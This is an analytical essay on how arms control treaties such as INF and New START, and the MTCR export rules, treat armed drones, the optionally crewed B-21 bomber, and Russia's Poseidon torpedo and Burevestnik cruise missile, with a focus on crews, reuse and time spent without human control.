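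The public quarrel began in July 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it and made complaints of its own. *Russia Shrugs Off U.S. Accusations of Nuclear Treaty Violation* (The Moscow Times, 2014) reports the Russian Foreign Ministry's claim that American armed drones count as ground-based cruise missiles under the treaty. The ministry also complained about the target missiles used in U.S. missile defence tests and about planned interceptor launchers in Romania and Poland.

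The ministry did not name a drone or explain its reasoning, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. A Reaper is unmanned, has an engine and wings, takes off from land, and fires missiles at ground targets. Some American armed drones have ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. It makes no difference that they carry only conventional weapons, because the ban covered missiles with nuclear, conventional or "exotic" warheads. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* describes the 1988 clarification that established this.

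The INF Treaty also had a rule that covered whole types of missile. Under the treaty text printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), if one missile was flight-tested or deployed "for weapon delivery," all missiles of that type counted as weapon-delivery vehicles. On Russia's reading of the treaty, this rule would have made even a Reaper that had never carried a weapon illegal.

Russia's Foreign Ministry repeated the complaint in 2017, according to the Arms Control Association. Interfax's *Issue of U.S.' strike drones must be resolved within legal framework* reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called in December 2018 for a solution within the treaty's legal framework. By February 2019 the United States had announced its withdrawal, and Eurasia Review's *Russia Tells US To Destroy Tomahawk Launchpads And Attack Drones* reports that Moscow was demanding that Washington dispose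 of the drones. The treaty ended that August with the dispute unresolved.

### Washington's answers, checked against the text

Some of the American answers are weak. In Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014), Thomas Moore, who had handled arms control on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, objected that Moscow had offered no evidence that any American drone was a "weapon-delivery vehicle", or that the United States had tested or deployed one for weapon delivery. But American drones had by then been firing missiles in combat for more than a decade.

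The Congressional Research Service argues that a drone is a platform that carries weapons, not a weapon itself, which is how most people would describe a Reaper. But SALT II's protocol had a rule about cruise missiles whose warheads go to separate aim points during the flight, so its drafters thought a vehicle could release several weapons on the way and still be a cruise missile. New START's explanation of "weapon-delivery vehicle" for ballistic missiles likewise includes missiles that carry a weapon as well as those used as one.

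The Congressional Research Service also points out that a cruise missile leaves its launcher behind, while a drone takes off and lands like an aircraft. This is true of the Reaper but less accurate for the Shadow, a smaller drone on the State Department's list of armed models, which takes off from a catapult. The INF Treaty does not settle whether that catapult counts as a launcher, because it circularly defines a launcher of ground-launched cruise missiles as a mechanism for launching ground-launched cruise missiles.

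Its argument most relevant to autonomy is that drones "do not necessarily meet the treaty's definition of unmanned and self-propelled", because pilots on the ground fly them. It gives no reason to doubt that drones are self-propelled, and no such reason fits an aircraft with its own engine. The doubt about "unmanned" deserves more attention, because it would turn the word into a test of human control. A machine would count as manned if somebody was flying it, wherever that person sat.

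Counting a remotely piloted airplane as manned would resolve the contradiction in START I, because it could then be a "manned machine" and so an airplane. But SALT II is evidence against this reading. Its drafters evidently considered target drones "pilotless", since they saw a need to exempt them, and crews on the ground commonly fly target drones by radio. The reading would also have created a large loophole in the INF Treaty. Either government could have fitted a banned cruise missile with a camera and a radio link, had an operator fly it remotely, and declared it manned.

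The official American position avoided this problem. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that drones are "two-way, reusable systems" and that the treaty did not restrict them. According to the fact sheet in DefenseMirror, the legal basis is that the treaty uses "missile" to mean something that goes one way.

The INF Treaty defines a cruise missile as a "vehicle" and does not specify whether it returns. A treaty's definition of a term normally displaces the everyday meaning. But governments are also supposed to read a treaty's words in context and in light of its purpose, which here was to eliminate missiles, and nobody in ordinary speech calls an aircraft that lands after its mission a missile. SALT II's phrase "point of impact" fits the American view, as does the START I commentary, which distinguished remotely piloted airplanes from cruise missiles years before armed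 Predators existed.

The words START I added, "a missile that is", could support either side. The negotiators may have been writing down what everyone had always understood, or they may have noticed that the INF definition was too broad and narrowed it, which would mean that the INF Treaty did cover armed drones. On balance, the American reading is the more sensible account of what the two governments agreed to in 1987, although the Russian reading is closer to the words they used.

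Russia's own conduct counts against its reading. The State Department noted that Russian firms had been developing armed drones for years. Moore thought Moscow went public with its complaint only because Washington had accused it of a violation. He was probably right about the timing, although the complaint was much older.

The two governments could have settled the dispute by agreeing in writing to exempt reusable drones. Such an exemption would have been no harder to draft than the exclusions they had accepted in START I. In January 1991 the United States told Soviet negotiators in writing that Pegasus, a rocket that launches satellites from under an aircraft, was not a ballistic missile under that treaty, and the Soviet side accepted the statement. The treaty's definition of an air-launched cruise missile also covers only types tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December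 1986. According to the commentary that FAS reproduces, the American side chose that date to leave out the Tomahawk, a naval missile that had flown from an aircraft earlier. But by 2014, neither government had much interest in helping the other fix an awkward definition.

### Crew, reuse or human control

Under the American reading of the INF Treaty, whether an armed drone counted as a cruise missile depended on whether it returned, not on whether a person controlled it. A drone that followed a programmed route, chose and bombed its own targets, and flew home without human intervention would have been legal at any range. A drone with a warhead in its nose, steered by an operator through a camera until it hit something, would have been a banned cruise missile if it could fly more than 500 kilometres from a launcher on land.

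Under the Russian reading, both would have been banned because nobody is aboard. Russia's test was whether the weapon carried a crew, while the United States' test was whether it could be reused. Neither government's test was whether a human controlled it, and the State Department's fact sheet did not include the Congressional Research Service's suggestion that a remote pilot might make a drone "manned."

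Reuse is easier to verify than human control, because anyone watching an airfield can see a drone land, while how much of the flight a person controlled depends on software and radio links. The dispute over the launchers in Romania and Poland shows how hard it is to prove such facts to another country. Those launchers share parts with the Mk-41, a naval launcher that can fire Tomahawks. The State Department answered that the land version could not fire them because, among other things, it lacked the software and fire-control hardware, but the Congressional Research Service thought this might be hard to prove to Russia. SALT II had required visible differences between similar aircraft with different roles, but the INF Treaty had no such requirement for launchers.

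### The 300-kilometre and 500-kilogram rule

Washington faced the same question in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), where it had long accepted the broader category. The MTCR is an informal arrangement, also from 1987, through which a group of states coordinate exports of missiles and related technology. It began as an effort to stop the spread of nuclear delivery systems. Category I, which has the strictest controls, covers complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The 500-kilogram threshold reflects the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead.

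The category's text, quoted in Christopher Ford's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (New Paradigms Forum), lists cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones together. Members are to approach any such export with a "strong presumption of denial", whether or not the aircraft returns, is flown from the ground, or has ever carried a weapon. This makes sense for an export rule, because a buyer could put a weapon in a reconnaissance drone's payload bay. But it meant that the United States treated large drones as missiles in its export policy while insisting to Russia that the ones it flew were not missiles.

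Ford was the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation when Washington changed its approach. He argued that many drones technically met the definition but posed no threat as nuclear delivery systems, and that the regime was "gravely out of date" for them.

The United States first sought its partners' agreement to change the rules. From 2017 it submitted a series of proposals, described in *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2021), to relax the guidelines for drones below a certain speed. One version included a method for measuring the speed and a definition of "cruise missile", presumably so that the relaxed rules would not also cover slow cruise missiles. The MTCR works by consensus, and its members did not all agree to the proposals.

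In July 2020 the Trump administration, acting alone, announced that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which is less restricted and allows case-by-case decisions. A Reaper flies at roughly half that speed and a Tomahawk slightly above it, so the limit was convenient for an American exporter. Outsiders can measure speed, as they can the ranges and silo dimensions used in the arms treaties, but it does not show whether a person is flying the aircraft.

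The policy moved further in September 2025, when the State Department said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. That brought American export policy closer to what Washington had told Moscow about the Reaper. The MTCR's text still puts such drones in the same category as cruise missiles.

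## The B-21 and bombers that could fly with or without a crew

The B-21 Raider is the stealth bomber that will replace the American B-2. It will carry nuclear and conventional weapons, and the U.S. Air Force has kept open the option of flying it without a crew. New START expired before the first B-21 reached an operational base, but the treaty's text shows how its rules for counting bombers would apply to an aircraft that may or may not have a crew.

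### How New START counted bombers

According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the Senate, a bomber was "heavy" if any aircraft of its type had a range of more than 8,000 kilometres or was equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles. Long-range missiles were those that fly more than 600 kilometres. The treaty included bombers that carried them because the missile can cover the distance that a shorter-range bomber cannot. The parties measured a bomber's range without refuelling and with 7,500 kilograms of weapons, and assumed that it would land with no more than 5 percent of its fuel left.

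The treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead because counting the weapons actually aboard, as it did for missiles, would have given a total of zero, since neither country keeps its bombers loaded from day to day. Zero was too low because ground crews could load the bombers from stores at or near their bases. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010), the United States wanted to count and verify the warheads at bomber bases. Russia refused, perhaps because it did not want inspectors there or because it did not regard stored weapons as deployed, and the two sides settled on one warhead per bomber.

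They could have settled on a higher number. The American analysis justifies the low count on the ground that bombers "are not fast-flying, first-strike weapons" and so help stability. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that a government can recall bombers in flight. START I's rules had been lenient too, counting a bomber with cruise missiles as carrying fewer than it could hold and a bomber without them as carrying one warhead. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat whom the Center quotes, wrote that Washington had pushed for such treatment for some forty years. Washington also had a selfish reason, since it had more nuclear bombers than Moscow.

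The lower count for bombers came closer to rewarding human control than any other rule in the strategic treaties. But a bomber qualified simply by being a bomber, and its owner never had to show that anyone could call it back. Every bomber was both slow and recallable, so the negotiators did not have to decide which quality justified the lower count.

An uncrewed bomber would be just as slow, but recall would depend on its radio link or its programming. During the Cold War, American bombers on alert flew toward the Soviet Union with instructions to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. Engineers could program an uncrewed bomber to do the same, so it would turn back even if its radio failed. Recall therefore doesn't require a crew, although a pilot could question a suspicious order.

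### A crew requirement two definitions down

New START, like START I, defined an aircraft as a "manned machine". Its definitions of a heavy bomber and a bomber did not mention a crew, but a bomber had to be an airplane, and an airplane had to be an aircraft.

"Manned" makes more sense as a description of what an aircraft is built for than of whether anyone is aboard. A bomber parked overnight with an empty cockpit still counted, and a new one counted once its airframe first left the assembly building, even if no pilot had ever sat in it. If this reading is right, a B-21 with a cockpit would have been manned even on a flight without pilots. It would have counted as one delivery vehicle and one warhead, like a crewed B-21, and adding software for uncrewed flight would not have changed that.

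Read literally, New START would not have treated a B-21 built without a cockpit as a bomber, because the aircraft would have fallen into the gap that START I's definitions had left for large drones. The rule about types would not clearly have closed that gap, because it only extended a range or a weapon from one bomber to others of its type, and each of them still had to be a bomber. The aircraft would not have been a ballistic missile either, and New START set no separate limit on cruise missiles. The treaty's drafters defended counting bombers leniently partly on the ground that they are slow and stabilizing, but a drone that could carry nuclear bombs across an ocean would have added nothing to the American total, while the same airframe with two seats would have added one.

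Moscow would surely have objected. Article V let either side raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body. But Vaddi and Acton (2020) point out in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* that the two governments would then have had to agree on whether the weapon counted, and that its owner could have kept deploying it while they argued.

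### What the Air Force has said about crews

The idea of an uncrewed mode is older than the B-21. *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026) cites a September 2015 Pentagon Inspector General's report on the programme that produced the bomber. The programme's requirements included at least a stated desire for an optionally piloted mode, or for a way to add one quickly. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions and Advanced Automation* reports that, before the aircraft's public unveiling in 2022, a source familiar with the work said the developers were keeping open the option to add pilotless flight later. Officials still describe fully uncrewed sorties as a later step.

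The best-known statement about crews on nuclear missions came in 2016 from General Robin Rand, who then led Air Force Global Strike Command. He said that if pressed, "I like the man in the loop", particularly on missions with nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, take him to mean that the B-21 would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons. His words sound more like a strong preference than a rule, and Depp and Scharre acknowledge that he was not stating official policy.

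More recently, the Air Force has debated whether the B-21 needs a second pilot. In November 2025, reports emerged that it was considering a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who manages weapons and sensors but is not a qualified pilot. General Thomas Bussiere, then the head of Global Strike Command, had recommended this. His successor, General Stephen Davis, said in January 2026 that nobody had made a final decision. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the Air Force announced on 9 July 2026 that the B-21 would have a crew of two, but did not give the criteria for its choice.

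Long missions are likely why the B-21 will have two pilots. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (2026) notes that B-2s flew for about 37 hours to bomb Iranian nuclear facilities and return to Missouri, and the Air Force expects the B-21 to fly similar missions. With two pilots, one can sleep while the other flies.

The decision settles how the Air Force will normally operate the aircraft but does not change the option of flying it without a crew. In *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, the U.S. Air Force neither rules out flights without pilots nor promises that a crew will accompany every nuclear weapon.

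### Why a government might want a nuclear drone, or refuse one

The same 37-hour mission shows one attraction of an uncrewed bomber, because it would not need beds, food or a toilet. If tankers could refuel it, it might stay airborne for days. A government that feared losing its bombers on the ground could keep some in the air, and no crew would die if an enemy shot one down.

Depp and Scharre think this ability to wait is the danger. A president who orders a nuclear missile launch has decided to carry out a nuclear strike, but a bomber sent on patrol can return without attacking. A government could send up a nuclear-armed drone as a warning, or to have it closer to a target in case of war, and decide later whether to attack. Meanwhile, it would be relying on a radio link and the drone's own software to keep control of a nuclear weapon.

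The American military has lost control of unarmed drones before. In 2011, operators lost contact with an RQ-170, a secret stealth drone, over Afghanistan, and Iran obtained it. In 2017, a small Army drone lost its link in southern Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver. The Army drone has little in common with a strategic bomber, but the RQ-170 was an advanced aircraft on a sensitive mission. Losing a nuclear-armed drone in the same way could give another country a nuclear weapon or make a crisis worse.

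Crews have not always prevented accidents. Crewed B-52s on airborne alert crashed with hydrogen bombs in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, spreading radioactive material in both places. These crashes are an argument against flying nuclear weapons in peacetime, but they do little to weaken the case for a crew. A pilot who loses radio contact can still fly the weapon home, while a drone that loses contact can do only what its programmers foresaw.

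Depp and Scharre conclude that people should keep direct, physical control of a nuclear weapon until a government decides to use it. They want the United States to declare that it will not put nuclear weapons on any uncrewed vehicle designed to return, in the air or under water. The declaration would not affect missiles, which do not return. Washington made the same distinction in the dispute over armed drones and the INF Treaty, but Depp and Scharre make it to preserve human control.

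### The quarrel over 56 launch tubes and 41 bombers

If a treaty distinguished bombers that need a crew from those that don't, each side would want proof that the other had declared its aircraft accurately. New START produced a similar dispute over whether bombers and submarine launch tubes had lost their nuclear role.

A country could take a bomber out of the count by eliminating or converting it. Elimination meant cutting off a wing or the tail, or cutting the fuselage in two, and leaving the pieces where satellites could see them for 60 days. The cut had to be obviously away from an assembly joint. Conversion meant altering a bomber so that it could not use nuclear weapons, or a launcher so that it could not launch its missiles. The owner could devise its own method, but had to show the other side the first converted example of each type and make later ones available for inspection for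 30 days. The other side could question the method in the joint commission, but could not make the owner wait for an answer.

The United States relied on conversions to get under the treaty's limits by February 2018, but Russia rejected the methods used to convert 56 Trident launchers and 41 B-52H bombers. The figure of 56 matches a plan described by the Federation of American Scientists to reduce the number of launch tubes on each of the 14 Trident submarines by four, to 20, which would leave 280 in all. The figure of 41 is Russia's own and is harder to check because the Air Force converted only part of its B-52H fleet.

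U.S. government data for 1 March 2019 put the American total of deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers at 800, exactly the number permitted. If the 97 disputed items still counted, the real total was 897.

On the submarines, the Americans removed components from each tube and fixed a steel cover over the top. Russia objected that a crew could easily remove the cover, and that with the cover on, inspectors could not see whether the tube could still hold a missile. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), an independent research site, largely agreed. It said that unbolting the cover and putting back the gas generator, which ejects the missile, might not be trivial but would make the tube work again. It suggested filling the tubes with concrete or doing something similar.

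Moscow also claimed that a converted item stopped counting only after Russia had accepted the conversion method. The American analysis gives Russia no such veto, but it does require a method whose results the other side can confirm. Russia had the better argument on that point, because the United States would not let Russian inspectors check that the components were gone. Vaddi and Acton believe that the United States chose its method in good faith but would probably have made the same complaint in Russia's place.

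Russia had accepted an earlier conversion of four Trident submarines to carry cruise missiles. The Americans had made the tubes shorter and narrower, so a ballistic missile could no longer fit, and an inspector could confirm this with a tape measure.

Bombers were harder to convert in a way that Russia would accept. On each B-52H it converted, the United States cut the circuits that arm nuclear weapons and removed the switches used to prepare them. It kept the attachment points because conventional weapons use them too. Russia said it could not verify that the converted aircraft were unable to launch nuclear cruise missiles. It proposed stationing them at bases with no facilities for nuclear weapons, but the United States refused. Vaddi and Acton interpret the proposal as a tacit admission that no technical change to the aircraft would have satisfied Russia. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*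 likewise says that converting a bomber is "never truly irreversible".

The governments never settled the matter. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it also stopped sending notifications about conversions, according to the State Department (2025).

### Software and seats

Restoring a converted B-52H would require parts, tools and access to each aircraft's wiring. Restoring a deleted flight program might take little more than a cable and a copy of the file, and technicians could do it across a whole fleet. The B-21's designers deliberately made such changes easier. TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* describes an open digital architecture meant to speed up the addition of new functions. If the United States promised that its nuclear B-21s had only software that needed a pilot, Russia would be getting a weaker assurance than the severed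 circuits it has already rejected.

One reply is that a crew needs physical equipment, including seats, windows, displays, oxygen and a way to escape. Davis expects the B-21 to have room for the crew to rest and prepare food as well. Inspectors could look for all of this without examining the software, and New START already gave them the right to examine features that distinguished one version of a bomber from another. Adding a cockpit to an airframe designed without one would also take far longer than loading a program.

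This reply works for a bomber that has no cockpit, because inspectors can see that it flies without a pilot. They learn much less from finding two seats, because an optionally crewed bomber has them too. The pilots of a modern stealth bomber move its control surfaces through a computer, and a program could send that computer the same commands. A treaty could therefore fairly easily limit bombers that cannot carry a crew, but would struggle to limit those that can fly with or without one. The B-21 would be one of these if the Air Force ever adds the uncrewed mode.

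Russia's idea of separate bases might help. Vaddi and Acton proposed a version of it for the B-21 and the PAK-DA, Russia's planned bomber. Aircraft meant only for conventional missions would be exempt from the count if they stayed at bases without any facilities for nuclear weapons. A treaty could require the same of bombers able to fly uncrewed, and inspectors would then check the base for nuclear storage instead of checking the aircraft's software. But they would still need to know which bombers the rule covered. If one B-21 had flown without a crew, Russia could reasonably assume that any other B-21 could too after a software update. The rule would then keep nuclear weapons away from every B-21, including those with two pilots aboard, and the United States would be unlikely to accept that for its main nuclear bomber.

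## Poseidon and Burevestnik: nuclear weapons that travel for hours or days without a crew

Russia has tested two nuclear weapons that carry no crew and take much longer to arrive than a ballistic missile. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, 24 metres long, that a crewed submarine carries to sea and releases. Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall, is a cruise missile that also runs on a small reactor. Vladimir Putin presented both in March 2018. New START limited neither, because it covered only ballistic missiles and heavy bombers.

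Russia designed Poseidon and Burevestnik to get past American missile defences, according to Hruby's technical review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The interceptors that protect the United States aim at warheads in space, and neither weapon goes there. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* points out that Russia could still hit the United States with a significant number of its other strategic weapons.

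The reactor also means that fuel no longer limits how long the weapon can operate away from the people who launched it. An ordinary cruise missile runs out of fuel after a few hours, but a reactor can outlast any route on Earth. Burevestnik's reactor heats air to propel the missile. Scientific American's *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* explains that an "open" design blows the air straight through the reactor and releases radioactive particles, while a "closed" one uses a heavy heat exchanger to keep the exhaust clean. According to TWZ, Jake Hecla and Scott Kemp of MIT concluded in June 2026 that Burevestnik probably leaves a radioactive trail. Hecla called the missile "possible, but wildly expensive and very dangerous".

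### What the tests showed

On 21 October 2025, a Burevestnik took off from Novaya Zemlya, a group of Russian islands in the Arctic. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told Putin that it had covered 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. According to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), the missile headed northeast, then banked and flew in loops for hours.

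The distance and duration are Gerasimov's figures. The defence ministry released no video of the flight, according to *Russia is likely preparing new test of 'Burevestnik' cruise missile*, a report on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET. Still, outside analysts broadly accept that something flew for a long time. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) cites the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which described the flight as apparently the missile's first successful long-endurance test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted at least 13 earlier tests since 2016, with only two partial successes, and an explosion during a test in 2019 killed five people.

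Flying in loops demonstrates the missile's endurance, but it is much weaker evidence that the missile could navigate across an ocean to a target it had never approached before.

The evidence for Poseidon is thinner. Russia tested it on 29 October 2025 in the Kara Sea, east of Novaya Zemlya. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, quotes Putin's account that a submarine launched the torpedo with a booster engine and the reactor then started and ran "for a certain period of time". The quoted account gives no exact duration, distance, speed or depth. The range of 10,000 kilometres and depth of 1,000 metres that Nilsen reports are design claims that no published test result supports. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon "nuclear super torpedo" goes to sea* (2026) adds that Russia cannot test the complete weapon without risking an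 environmental disaster, and that nobody has confirmed that a finished, deployable Poseidon exists.

On 4 November 2025, Putin announced that both weapons were ready for deployment, but his later statements were more modest. In August 2026, *Носитель российского "оружия Судного дня" отправился в море* (Belkin, 2026), an article by the Russian outlet Vesti, mentioned him saying that work on Poseidon would soon be complete. The following month, 72news.ru's *Washington Examiner указал США на отсутствие аналогов ракете «Буревестник»* reported that he had described work on both systems as in its final stage, and that Russia was preparing new Burevestnik tests. Aircraft that track missiles had already gathered on Novaya Zemlya in late August. Cole's survey of 25 November mentions no later test of either weapon and finds little independently verified information about whether either is operational.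 *STRATDELA #48* (STRATDELA Newsletter, 2026), a specialist round-up of 1 December, has news of two Russian ballistic missiles but none of Poseidon or Burevestnik.

Construction of the bases and submarines is easier to follow. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine that Russia built from the start to carry Poseidon, went to sea on 17 August 2026. It reportedly has six launch tubes and should join the Pacific Fleet in Kamchatka, possibly in 2027. The Belgorod, an older converted submarine, has four tubes. *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024) discusses satellite images of a probable deployment site for that missile about 300 miles north of Moscow, near a national nuclear storage facility.

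### Which jobs the machine does

Nilsen and The Insider both call Poseidon "autonomous", as most journalists do. Neither article says whether this means anything more than uncrewed.

The launch order is the best understood part, at least for Poseidon. A crewed submarine carries the torpedo, and someone aboard has to receive the order and release the weapon. Il Giornale's *Khabarovsk, il sottomarino russo che può lanciare i Poseidon* puts the Khabarovsk's crew at about 100. The order would probably come down the same chain of command as an order to fire a submarine's ballistic missiles, but Russia has not published the procedure or said what codes the crew would need. Burevestnik takes off from land, and presumably a crew launches it too.

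Both weapons certainly navigate themselves. Satellite navigation signals do not penetrate seawater, so Poseidon must work out its position from gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the error grows with time. If it drifted by one nautical mile a day, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would be about six kilometres off after three days. That might not matter much for a very large warhead aimed at a harbour, but the torpedo also has to avoid underwater mountains. It could correct its position by comparing sonar readings with a chart of the seabed, but others could detect the sonar. Burevestnik could use satellites, the stars or the shape of the ground below. *Burevestnik*, an analyst's study of the missile, notes that most of its technical characteristics remain classified, so it is not known which combination of these methods the missile uses.

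According to Zee News' *पुतिन का 'मृत्यु दानव', दुनिया कह रही 'फ्लाइंग चर्नोबेल'*, Gerasimov reported that Burevestnik had carried out all the set vertical and horizontal manoeuvres, and that this showed how well it could evade air defences. The word "set" suggests that engineers had written the manoeuvres into the flight plan beforehand. Gerasimov did not claim that the missile could detect an unexpected radar and choose a new route around it, which would be more demanding. Poseidon reportedly relies on its depth and speed for protection, and it is unknown whether it would also react to a pursuer.

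Whether planners can set Poseidon's target in advance depends on what Russia wants to hit. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a weapon against coastal targets in the United States. A port stays in one place, so a planner can enter its coordinates before the submarine leaves. But in his 2018 speech, Putin also listed aircraft carrier groups, which move, among the targets, and il Giornale reports that military analysts think Poseidon could be very effective against them.

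A carrier would be a different problem because it moves. If a submarine released Poseidon 500 kilometres away, the torpedo would need almost four hours to cover that distance at its reported top speed of 70 knots, or about 130 kilometres an hour. In that time, a carrier steaming at 30 knots could move more than 200 kilometres in any direction. Without new information from outside, the torpedo would have to search for the carrier and distinguish it from other ships, which would mean a machine was choosing the target of a nuclear weapon. Russia has not shown Poseidon doing this, and H. I. Sutton, a submarine analyst whom il Giornale cites, considers much of what people say about the weapon exaggerated or too speculative.

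Even less is known about detonation. Reported yields range from 2 to 100 megatons. Russian propagandists have promised a radioactive tsunami, but The Insider says modelling has ruled that out. A fuze presumably fires when the weapon reaches a set place or time. Deciding what should happen if it doesn't get there is harder. An ICBM's warhead lands somewhere within half an hour, whatever goes wrong, but a torpedo could lose its position, catch in a net or lie damaged on the seabed with an intact warhead. Its designers must have decided years earlier whether it should then disarm itself, explode or do nothing, without knowing whose coast it would be lying off or whether the war would still be going on.

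### Why radio does not reach a deep torpedo

Salt water conducts electricity, so a radio wave entering it drives small currents that drain the wave's energy. In typical seawater, the wave loses about 63 percent of its remaining strength roughly every 250/√f metres, where f is its frequency in hertz.

At the frequencies that satellites use, that distance is less than a centimetre. At 20,000 hertz, which navies use to reach submarines just below the surface, it is 1.8 metres. Russia also has a transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that works at about 82 hertz, where the distance is 28 metres. At a depth of 100 metres, its signal has about 3 percent of its original strength, enough for a sensitive receiver to pick up. At 1,000 metres, less than one part in a thousand trillion remains.

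A recall order could be very short, so it would not matter that such a transmitter needs minutes to send a few letters. To receive them, Poseidon would have to come up or trail an antenna or a buoy near the surface. Sound travels much farther than radio under water, but the sender would need powerful sources in the right places, and the noise of a fast torpedo could drown out the signal. Poseidon would have to rise into shallower water near the end of its journey anyway, because most continental shelves are less than 200 metres deep, and an order could in principle reach it there.

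Nobody outside Russia knows whether Poseidon carries a receiver, but its purpose makes one less likely. Nilsen describes it as a second-strike weapon, for use after the first exchange of a nuclear war. By then the transmitters and the people authorized to use them might be gone, so a torpedo that waited for permission to continue would be useless. A torpedo that continued unless someone cancelled the attack would avoid that problem, but an enemy who obtained the code could also cancel it. Strategic Air Command refused destruct devices on its missiles because it feared the same thing.

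Burevestnik flies through the air, so a recall order could physically reach it. It reportedly flies at only 50 to 100 metres, so a ground station would lose line of sight to it within some tens of kilometres, but a satellite or an aircraft could relay the order. During tests, Russian aircraft collect the missile's telemetry, which shows that it can send data but not that the operational version would accept a command.

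### How long each weapon is out of human hands

If a weapon accepts no commands after launch, its time without human control is the distance it travels divided by its speed. For an ICBM, that is about half an hour. Burevestnik's test flight covered 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours, an average of about 933 kilometres an hour, which is roughly the speed of an airliner. Those 15 hours are an upper limit on the time without human control during the test, because Russian engineers may well have been able to destroy the missile if it strayed.

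Poseidon's reported range is 10,000 kilometres, but its speed is a guess. At 70 knots, or 129.6 kilometres an hour, it would take about 77 hours to travel that far. The slower speeds of 30 and 10 knots are assumptions.

| Weapon | Distance (km) | Speed (km/h) | Time without human control | Compared with an ICBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | intercontinental | varies | 0.5 hours | 1 |
| Burevestnik, claimed test flight | 14,000 | 933 | 15 hours | 30 times |
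| Poseidon at 70 knots | 10,000 | 129.6 | 77 hours (3.2 days) | 154 times |
| Poseidon at 30 knots | 10,000 | 55.6 | 180 hours (7.5 days) | 360 times |
| Poseidon at 10 knots | 10,000 | 18.5 | 540 hours (22.5 days) | 1,080 times |

Russia may run Poseidon closer to the slower speeds. The power needed to move through water rises with roughly the cube of speed, so 70 knots takes nearly thirteen times as much power as 30, and a fast torpedo is easier to hear. The shortest route from Kamchatka to Los Angeles is about 6,600 kilometres, which would take five days at 30 knots. The submarine can shorten the trip by releasing the weapon closer to its target. Because Poseidon and Burevestnik are both powered by reactors, either might also wait somewhere on the way, and could then be out for longer than the journey itself takes.

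### Is a long journey a kind of autonomy?

Suppose Russia releases a Poseidon at noon on a Monday and it travels 10,000 kilometres at 30 knots. The two governments agree on a ceasefire on Thursday. The torpedo, still underwater, explodes in an American harbour around midnight the following Monday, carrying out an order that a person gave before the ceasefire and that nobody would have given on the day of the explosion.

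The best argument for treating long unsupervised travel as a new kind of autonomy is that the judgement behind a decision to use a nuclear weapon can go out of date before the weapon arrives. An ICBM's half-hour flight leaves little time for that. Over a week, the enemy might surrender, or the launching government might fall or discover that its warning had been false. The weapon would carry on regardless, with software handling every difficulty its designers had foreseen. A longer journey brings more of these difficulties, so more of the outcome depends on rules written in peacetime.

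*Nuclear Arms Control in an Evolving World*, by James, Klein and Medvedev, lists autonomous nuclear capabilities among the disruptive technologies that existing treaties did not explicitly address. One of its conditions for stability is that the target has enough time before detonation to verify that an attack is happening. A slow weapon ought to provide plenty of time, but only if somebody detects it. Satellites detect an ICBM launch within moments, whereas an undetected Poseidon gives no warning. If it exploded after a ceasefire, its victims might reasonably take the explosion for a new attack.

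The opposing view is that none of this makes the weapon autonomous. A planner picks the harbour, the route and the conditions for detonation, and an officer releases the torpedo. It then follows instructions, as a Minuteman does. On this view, a slow weapon that cannot be recalled is dangerous because those who launched it may come to regret it, not because it makes decisions. If duration made a weapon autonomous, the same torpedo with the same software would become more autonomous by slowing from 70 knots to 30, which is absurd.

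Defenders of Poseidon could add that a second-strike weapon has less need of recall, because little would be left to reconsider once Russian cities were in ruins. This assumes that Russia would wait until then to launch. But a weapon that needs a week to arrive gives Russia a reason to send it early in a crisis, when recall would matter most, either as a threat or in case the submarine carrying it is lost.

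The sceptics are right to question the word "autonomous". For a fixed target, nothing that Russia has demonstrated requires Poseidon or Burevestnik to make a choice that people make for an ICBM. This would change if Russia developed Poseidon to hunt carriers, because it would then have to search for its target, however long it spent at sea. The danger in the ceasefire example remains, though, because it comes from the time the weapon spends without human control, which does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is.

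Bombers are slow and can be recalled. Poseidon is far slower than any bomber, but it may be impossible to recall. If New START counted bombers leniently only because they are slow, the same reasoning would justify counting Poseidon even more leniently than a B-52.

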